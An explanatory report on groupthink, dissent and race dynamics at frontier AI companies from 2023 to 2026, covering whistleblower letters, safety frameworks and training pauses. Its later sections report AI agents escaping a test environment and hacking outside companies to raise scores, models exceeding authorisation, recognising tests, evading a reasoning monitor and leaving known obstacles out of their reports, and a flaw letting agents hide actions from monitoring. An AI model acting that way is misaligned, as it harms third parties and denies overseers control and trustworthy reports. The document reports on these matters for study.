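Secrecy could isolate a developer's employees. Hiding an unreleased model from rivals also hides it from outside critics, so employees hear mostly from colleagues. Isolation was among the best predictors of groupthink in McCauley's comparison. The only laboratory study of isolation that Esser found gave mixed results. Isolated groups considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they felt more vulnerable and consulted experts more often.

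A distrusted rival could be both an outside threat and a moral reason to hurry. If employees believe that a reckless competitor will win unless they do, they can see an objection to the schedule as help for that competitor. A 1979 study by Tetlock supports part of this idea. Leaders' public statements in Janis's groupthink cases were more simplistic and praised their own side more than leaders' statements in the well-handled cases, but they were no harsher about opponents.

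In Bénabou's model, a race could also encourage denial by giving people more to dread. He expects collective denial to be most common in ventures with new and complex technology, good prospects of profit, a small chance of disaster and members who can't easily leave. In a race, a rival might cause the disaster whatever one company does. The company's employees would then resemble the manager whose four colleagues carry on, because accepting the danger would mean dreading harm they could do little to prevent. Denial might spread between companies this way, and people who at first raced despite the danger might stop believing it was real.

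A race could also reduce groupthink. Competitors have a reason to expose one another's failures, and researchers whom several companies want to hire can disagree or leave at less risk. In Bénabou's model, people who can leave depend less on their colleagues' decisions, so denial is less tempting. This protection would be weaker for employees who hold company shares that they can't sell.

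## Agreement and dissent inside AI companies

OpenAI wanted its employees to be "perfectly aligned" with its mission, and Douglas Yeung argued in a 2024 San Francisco Chronicle commentary, *AI companies say safety is a priority. It’s not*, that this produced a lot of groupthink. He wrote that groups with a shared goal can become secretive, distrust outsiders, and punish or expel members who disagree. Current and former employees had already accused OpenAI in an open letter of stifling dissent.

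Punishing critics differs from Janis's groupthink, in which members come to believe in the plan. An employee who keeps quiet for fear of losing their job still sees the danger. Yeung also cites the Challenger launch, but says the managers may have felt pressure to avoid a delay. To tell groupthink from fear or commercial pressure, we need to know what employees privately believe as well as what they say.

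### Pressure to keep quiet

An open letter usually called the "right to warn" letter appeared in June 2024. According to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking every AI company to give up agreements that stop staff from criticising it over safety. According to Engadget, they also asked for no retaliation against employees who raise concerns, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, and a culture of open criticism. Until the month before the letter, OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped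 these terms after they became public. It had also recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

Some companies have since put protections in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 90% for encouraging employees to speak up. Its staff can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy but contains no promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

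The results were worse for risk culture, defined here as making awareness of risk part of everyday work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, partly for safety drills and for interviewing its engineers about early signs of danger. Seven companies scored 10% or lower on having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions. OpenAI scored 50% on that measure for its Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group.

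Stelling and colleagues scored published documents and warn that a company's habits may be better or worse than its framework suggests. xAI, for example, scored 75% for encouraging employees to speak up and 50% for risk culture, yet in July 2026 it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index and the framework scores measure different things, so they can both be right. A company with a low risk-culture score has promised few defences against groupthink, but it may not suffer from it.

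### What earns praise

Companies can discourage caution without silencing anyone. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked research papers and blog posts before publication. Most of their comments were about how the work would look, and he says this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher, possibly the same person, says there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides.

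Grace Atwood, who works at Anthropic, says in her comment on the "Pacing the Frontier" statement that safety gets well-intentioned but brief attention across the industry before "it's right back to the race again".

These accounts come from only two or three people. If they are accurate, the problem starts with incentives. A researcher who avoids a project likely to produce bad news, because the company might not publish it, may fully understand the danger. But that choice also affects what colleagues believe. If five teams study a model and only the two with good news finish a paper, everyone else in the company sees two reassuring results and no worrying ones. They may then underestimate the danger even if they have no wish to please the group.

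### A small and inward-looking field

Janis listed isolation and similar backgrounds among the conditions for groupthink, and both are common in AI safety. The publication Transformer describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where researchers at companies, nonprofits and funders are often friends, housemates or partners. A small group of donors pays for much of the work outside the companies, and the largest of them also funds Transformer.

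David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual scientific venues. One answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The publication Transformer described a risk of "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth".

A bubble of this kind could make people exaggerate the danger as well as underestimate it. Transformer quotes a paper on AI "scheming", in which a system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. The researchers worry that a tight-knit community already convinced of the danger may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. One company could then have a safety team that overestimates the danger and a product team that underestimates it, with little contact between them. We can't infer from insularity alone which group has more influence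 over a launch.

Shared backgrounds also affect outside checks. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. A METR evaluator may have learned from the same people as the employees who built the model, and so may overlook the same things.

### Who leaves and who stays

A company can also come to agree and grow more confident because the people who disagree leave, even if nobody changes their mind or hides a doubt. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about AI. Each year 20% of the worried employees leave, compared with 10% of the others. After three years the worried share falls from 30% to 23%. If the company then hires another 1,000 people, 10% of whom are worried, the share falls to 15%.

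Many such departures are known, but nobody has published the rates. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that several people at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had quit in protest or gone public with grave concerns. In September three more researchers explained why they had left. Jacob Coxon, who had helped to train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry. Joe Benton, who had led an Anthropic team that studies how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves, joined METR, as did Josh Engels of Google DeepMind. According to *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report on the resignations, Engels had turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. He puts the chance of losing control of AI above 20%.

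Refusing to join a frontier developer matters as much as resigning from one, because either way, people as worried as Engels won't be in launch meetings to object. They can still object from outside, and METR has access to some of the companies' most capable internal models. But Benton warns that outsiders may learn too little. He points out that the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI's agents had reached the public internet.

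Selection can work differently at a company that people join because they fear AI. Anthropic's founders thought AI could go badly, and the company attracts employees who agree. The people most likely to leave are then those who stop believing that a careful company should build dangerous technology before somebody else does. Those who stay might be unusually worried about AI and also unusually convinced that Anthropic should build it.

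### More than a thousand signatures

"Pacing the Frontier", a public statement from July 2026, is the most visible evidence against a general diagnosis of groupthink. It had 1,134 signatories at launch and, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 by September. The signatories warn that AI progress could outrun their ability to understand or control the systems they build. We would expect groupthink to lead people to play down such a warning, yet the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI all signed the statement.

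Signing such letters also seems to have become easier. In 2024, nearly half of the 13 signatories of the "right to warn" letter withheld their names. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that chief executives and chief scientists were among those who signed in 2026. But 267 of the 1,134 signed anonymously, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Some may just have wanted privacy, but others may have feared for their careers.

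The two letters asked for different things, which limits the comparison. The 2024 signatories criticised their own employers, while those in 2026 made a request to the US government. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that request, and Amodei signed it himself, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the boss. Experiments on groupthink suggest that people tend to go along with a leader who has announced a preference, so some signatures could reflect conformity. A petition against one of Anthropic's own launches would be a stronger test of dissent.

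The wording also lets people with very different views sign. thezvi praises it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* because a signatory only has to think the world should prepare for a slowdown. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed even though he doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, complains that the statement understates the danger.

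thezvi also quotes a rough calculation of how many employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, the day of the launch, with staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is especially rough, because the staff number appears to cover only DeepMind, while some signatories work elsewhere in Google. At every company, more than 90% of employees had not signed. These employees may have disagreed with the statement, been afraid to sign it, not cared, or not heard about it in time. The share of Anthropic's staff who agreed with it could therefore be from about 10% to nearly 100%.

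### Warnings from the top

The heads of AI companies have warned of disaster for years, whereas the groups Janis studied in his work on groupthink underestimated the dangers of their plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Congress in 2023 that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years. He and three other Anthropic leaders also signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world".

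Transformer calls company leaders' warnings of catastrophe "safety-washing". On this view, the leaders present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology before anyone worse does, and their warnings can help to sell the product or keep critics quiet.

Private statements are a better guide to what executives believe, because they bring the company less publicity. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told a company-wide meeting in September that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other developers, although some might refuse. People who asked not to be named described the remarks to the press. Altman may have expected them to leak, but they match what he had said in public, which makes it less likely that his warnings are only marketing.

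Amodei's case suggests that a leader can sincerely fear AI in general and still overrate his own company. Two of Janis's symptoms, the illusion of invulnerability and the belief in the group's own morality, could coexist with that fear. Groupthink may therefore affect how employees see their own company more than how they see the technology, and a public letter or a chief executive's warning would not reveal it.

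### Open argument among staff

Employees do argue about the danger. After Coxon resigned, a dozen employees of several AI companies told the New York Times about the reaction, in an article that The Irish Times reprinted. "It's what we've all been saying," an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat. Another wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public." Six of the dozen said some employees were urging top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed.

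These colleagues knew that others shared their fears, which counts against both groupthink and pluralistic ignorance, at least within the chat. They also took their concerns to people who could act on them.

But a group chat is a poor sample of a company, since people tend to join chats with colleagues who think as they do. Some of the discussion also took place in encrypted messages and at private dinners, perhaps because people did not feel safe talking at work. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, says researchers long avoided speaking in public because they were afraid of seeming alarmist, and that this "shroud" of silence has begun to lift. Leahy doesn't work for any of these companies, but his description would explain why outsiders were surprised by opinions that insiders had shared for years.

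Employees have begun to organise as well. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their employers to their safety commitments. She encourages people who stay in their jobs to consider how to use their leverage. Worried employees who stay can object before a launch. They could speak more freely if they left, but they might no longer know what the company was planning.

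### Coxon's account of two companies

Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His comparison of his two former employers is his most useful claim for judging the groupthink diagnosis. According to TechSpot (2026), he said many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He says people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they expect everyone else to act irresponsibly, so they think they must build the technology themselves.

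On this account, people at OpenAI misjudge the danger, while people at Anthropic see it but respond to competition. Consistent with this, the share of staff who signed the July statement was about three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI. But the gap could also have arisen because Amodei's signature encouraged his staff, the organisers had more contacts at Anthropic, or OpenAI employs more people whose work has little to do with AI risk.

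Even if Coxon is right about OpenAI, its staff may not be suffering from groupthink. A salesperson or engineer may never think much about human extinction. Groupthink requires a wish for agreement, which Coxon doesn't describe.

He describes a belief at Anthropic as well as an incentive. Liu reports that he called it an arrogant gamble to accept the race and trust oneself to control how it ends. An employee who thinks Anthropic must win because nobody else will be careful is judging both Anthropic and its rivals. Either judgement could be mistaken, and colleagues who share both have little reason to question them.

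Coxon also says that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (The Washington Times, 2026). In the Challenger case, engineers saw a danger that managers dismissed. If AI companies show the opposite pattern, subordinates hiding bad news isn't their leaders' main problem. Senior staff may know more about unreleased models, or they may be freer to say what they think.

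Coxon is one of the few public critics to have worked at both companies, but he spent only three years at the two combined. He knew some teams better than others, and OpenAI may have changed since he left. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he didn't call either company's work fake.

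Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and had similar fears, but unlike Coxon, he stayed at Anthropic. The two men disagree about what one company can achieve in a race, and employees can't settle that question just by discussing the danger more openly.

### Groupthink, hidden doubts or incentives

Incentives best explain the public evidence, at least for senior staff and safety researchers. They say both publicly and privately that the danger is serious, while their companies keep building more capable systems. They also name specific pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα*, a Greek article that draws on Reuters, says each new capability can help OpenAI justify its next round of funding. Two people told the New York Times that the companies also fear that agreeing to slow down together could break antitrust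 law, which limits agreements between competitors.

This evidence calls for caution because people find it easier to blame competition for a risky decision than to admit that they misjudged the risk. The July statement's emphasis on competitive pressure also attracted people who already believed the incentive explanation. An employee who thought the main problem was overconfidence at their own company had less reason to sign.

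Pluralistic ignorance describes relations between companies better than conversations within them. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in both China and America, see that the others also want to slow down.

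If people had only been waiting to learn that others agreed with them, the statement should have removed much of the obstacle, but it could not make them trust one another. According to Reporter.gr, some employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but deep distrust between Altman and Amodei stands in the way. Each can now know that the other favours a slowdown in principle and still doubt that he would keep his word. That doubt leaves an incentive problem like the one in the race models.

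Groupthink has the weakest support as an explanation for the whole industry. It remains plausible for particular teams and beliefs, such as confidence in one's own company or in a favourite safety method. The evidence is mostly of conditions that could produce groupthink, such as insularity and too little challenge to managers. Nobody has published accounts like those from the Bay of Pigs or the Challenger launch, in which participants later described what each person knew, said and left out.

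### A survey that could settle more

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak, and some of them appear in it more than once. Coxon, Hubinger and Engels all signed the July statement. So did Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, whose warnings the New York Times quoted in September. The later comments from these five give more detail about their views but don't increase the number of people known to be worried. Marks says that many staff "desperately want to slow down", but gives no figure.

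The closest thing to a broad survey is a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers in general, conducted by the research group AI Impacts and cited by Fortune. The typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specifically mentioned losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is higher, since the poll's 10% had no such time limit.

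Such polls have their own selection problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a later AI Impacts survey, which invited about 20,000 researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an existential threat. If other sceptics did the same, the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are. Answers from people who don't work at frontier developers also can't show whether working at one changes what employees believe.

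No frontier developer or independent body appears to have published a confidential survey of a developer's whole staff. A random sample of 400 Anthropic employees would be enough to estimate the share of staff who are seriously worried to within about five percentage points, provided that nearly all 400 answered honestly. The survey should also ask people to guess what their colleagues think, because that would help distinguish between the three explanations.

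| Explanation | Employees' own view of the danger | Their guess about colleagues | Their view of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupthink | Low | Low | Unnecessary |
| Pluralistic ignorance | High | Low | Welcome, but they think few others want it |
| Incentives | High | High | Welcome if rivals slow down too |

Someone who carefully concluded that the danger was low would give the same answers as someone affected by groupthink, so the survey would need questions about how people reached their view, such as when they last heard a colleague argue against a launch and what happened next. A separate question about whether their own company handles the danger better than its rivals would test for the narrower kind of overconfidence.

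Surveyors would also have to follow people over time, including those who leave. If employees became less worried during their first two years, the company's culture might be changing their minds. If each person's level of worry stayed the same while the average fell, worried employees were leaving or new recruits were less worried. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI already mentions in its framework that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. A company that surveyed its staff would still need an independent body to collect the answers, since employees who fear retaliation won't confide in their managers.

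## What AI companies did under competitive pressure, 2023 to 2026

Employees' opinions are mostly private, but outsiders can see much of what their companies do. AI developers have loosened written promises, hurried launches and, in 2026, stopped some of their own training. In some cases the company named its rivals as a reason. In others, outsiders infer from the timing that competition played a part, which is weaker evidence because AI launches often fall close together anyway.

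### Hurried launches in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, and the next day Microsoft launched one in its search engine, Bing. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google. Bing's chatbot soon insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which was an easy fix. Nadella's remark is direct evidence that Microsoft wanted to force Google to react, but it doesn't show that Microsoft skipped tests it would have run without a rival.

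OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, and that they finished the tests in about a week. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. The evidence of a rushed schedule comes from employees, and the idea that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference is only an inference.

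The Decoder mentions further reports, from early 2025, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said at the time that it could improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed automated tests that could keep up. Automation can shorten a review without making it less thorough, but a company that releases models more often has less time to investigate a strange result.

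### OpenAI's rule for a careless rival

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets out how the company might respond to a less careful rival. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while one at the "Critical" threshold could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

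If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival did this.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its own safeguards stay "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to back this up.

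OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says more bluntly, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework objected to this line.

The argument for the rule is that safeguards achieve less when a criminal can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a cyberattack and OpenAI's safeguards block 90 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, those 90 can use it instead, and OpenAI's strict safeguards annoy legitimate customers without protecting anyone.

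This works only as long as the careless model is available. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 40% of attempts, and every other developer follows OpenAI's rule and relaxes its own from 90% to 45%. Each can truthfully say it is still more protective than the rival and has added almost nothing to the risk. If the rival then withdraws its model, 55 of the 100 criminals can still get help, compared with only 10 if the other developers had kept their safeguards at 90%. In Polborn's race model, developers likewise loosen their restrictions until they match the most reckless one.

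The argument also applies better to criminal misuse than to loss of control. A rival's careless release doesn't reduce the chance that OpenAI's own model will escape, so weaker precautions against escape would add to the danger. OpenAI's second condition should rule out an adjustment in that case, but OpenAI decides for itself whether an increase in risk is meaningful.

OpenAI openly cites competition here, and says it will remain more protective than its rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The rule doesn't prove that OpenAI has ever relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, but under the third condition, outsiders should at least find out if it does.

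### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its first safety framework, published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

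Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces that promise and cites a "collective action problem" as the reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This is direct evidence that competition influenced the change, although Anthropic was responding to a race it expected and did not claim that a particular rival had already forced the change.

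The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for the most capable models. If a model could help people with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for everyone. If a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against the most capable foreign spies and against their own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed logs and outside review in that case, but says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level".

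Anthropic still promises to delay a model as powerful as this in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it has a significant lead |
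| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The promise in the first row lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Neither promise to delay applies if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that this could easily happen.

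The promises fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader has room to slow down for a while, but a firm level with a determined rival gains no safety by slowing alone. In the second row, Anthropic does more than protect a lead. It tells rivals that it will wait too if they are all careful, and this kind of assurance can end a race driven by fear. But the promise requires proof about every competitor, including any that keep their progress secret.

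### Other reasons for the change

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited capability thresholds that turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish.

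A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a risk threshold doesn't know when to pause. Competition worsens this problem, though it would exist without rivals, because a developer moving more slowly could finish studying one model before building the next.

Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and says that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It gives the example of security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it says this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

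The earlier promise had some effect. Anthropic says it pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the company put the associated safeguards into force in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It also says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. These are the company's own claims, but they suggest that a firm commitment can get safeguards built. Anthropic has replaced the promise with more disclosure. It now publishes goals for its safety work, which it does not treat as binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outsiders can use this information to criticise the company's decisions, but not to block them. Outside experts will review some of the reports, though none of Anthropic's models required such a review in February.

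In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute attributes the loosening to AI companies giving in to their incentives. He also blames them for the race, because they resisted turning their voluntary commitments into law.

In the same weeks, Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, which fits this account less well. The Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This supports the claim that a rival will step in when one company refuses. But Anthropic accepted losing an important customer, and its app then rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Consumers can reward a refusal that makes the news, but few would notice if a company set a stricter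 threshold for pausing a training run.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4, which Anthropic adopted that month, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Axios identified the companies as Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and reported that the agents were trying to get a higher score. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

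Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both developers had been running the models without the safeguards they use on public versions. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what its agents were doing. Alan Chan of GovAI said that missing safeguards and too little adversarial testing were "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not say which ones.

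Even a careful company has a reason to test a model without safeguards, so their absence here doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI was hasty. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, to find out what a determined criminal could get out of it. Such tests depend heavily on good containment, and OpenAI overestimated its own. A company under less pressure might have built a better test environment, but that is an inference.

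### OpenAI slows down

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for its next model, Astra. After improving isolation and monitoring, it continued with smaller training runs under stricter controls.

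OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer. These runs were meant for future versions of Astra and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. On 28 August the company restarted a large run it had paused. It says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Astra had played no part in the attack, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Employees who wanted a pause could therefore cite the framework, though OpenAI also decided when it had met the requirement.

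Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that OpenAI was the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing only parts of the work and still intended to release Astra.

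OpenAI presented the slowdown as a choice of safety over speed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources towards safety work. Forkast quotes Altman telling TIME that AI safety matters more than "any company's momentum". It also quotes OpenAI's head of alignment, Mia Glaese, who said it was "very far from everything running back to normal".

Other developers slowed down too. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Neither company cited competition as a reason in these accounts, and a safety problem in its own model would be enough to explain each slowdown.

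### A launch, a second pause and a cancelled model

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Many rivals also released models that month. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, according to Axios. He may have thought Astra was safe enough and worried mainly about its successors.

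On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI calls the model "our most aligned model". After the Hugging Face incident, the company had built a new test of whether a model would exceed its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. In that test, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked unauthorised targets 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

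That is a large improvement, but Astra may have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model is already highly aware of evaluations.

Later in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company had teams of agents look for ways out of its research systems. They found several, including previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked.

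According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October. A rival that planned to pause until OpenAI resumed, and relied on this statement to know when, would have paused three weeks longer than OpenAI did. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reported that a review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

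During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that it did so after internal tests raised concerns about safety and alignment. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model fell short of what the company wanted on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how the model told users about its work.

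OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, on 17 November. It said the model had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Competition could well have influenced the date, but the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI may simply have released the model when it was ready.

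thezvi quotes the test results from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Reporting was also one of the two faults that OpenAI had named in GPT-6.1. The new model may still be better than 6.1 in this respect, because OpenAI compared it with the older GPT-6 Astra. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that the seven weeks had solved the underlying problem.

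### Whether a race model predicts the pauses

OpenAI paused its training alone, which a firm in a simple prisoner's dilemma should never do because it gains by rushing whatever its rival does. Altman said in a July Axios article that the Hugging Face incident had forced the pause. The same article reported that no single lab could risk slowing down by itself.

A race model can explain the pause if the incident meant that OpenAI stood to lose more by rushing than it would gain in the market. OpenAI had reason to think its potential losses had grown. Its agents had attacked other businesses, and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had also warned in its framework that a model able to get past its monitoring could undermine its control over every other risk. These losses would fall largely on OpenAI, so the same reasoning would not make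 it pause over a danger that threatened only outsiders.

The pauses were also short enough for a company to keep its position relative to competitors. If developers are about three months apart, a two-week pause uses up 15% of a lead and an 11-day pause 12%. The real loss was probably smaller because OpenAI continued some of its work. Anthropic risked more by postponing its next training run by at least six weeks, which could use up nearly half of such a lead. It did not wait for OpenAI to agree to the same delay. The 2026 policy probably didn't require the delay either, because it commits Anthropic to delaying only when Anthropic is well ahead or all its competitors are careful.

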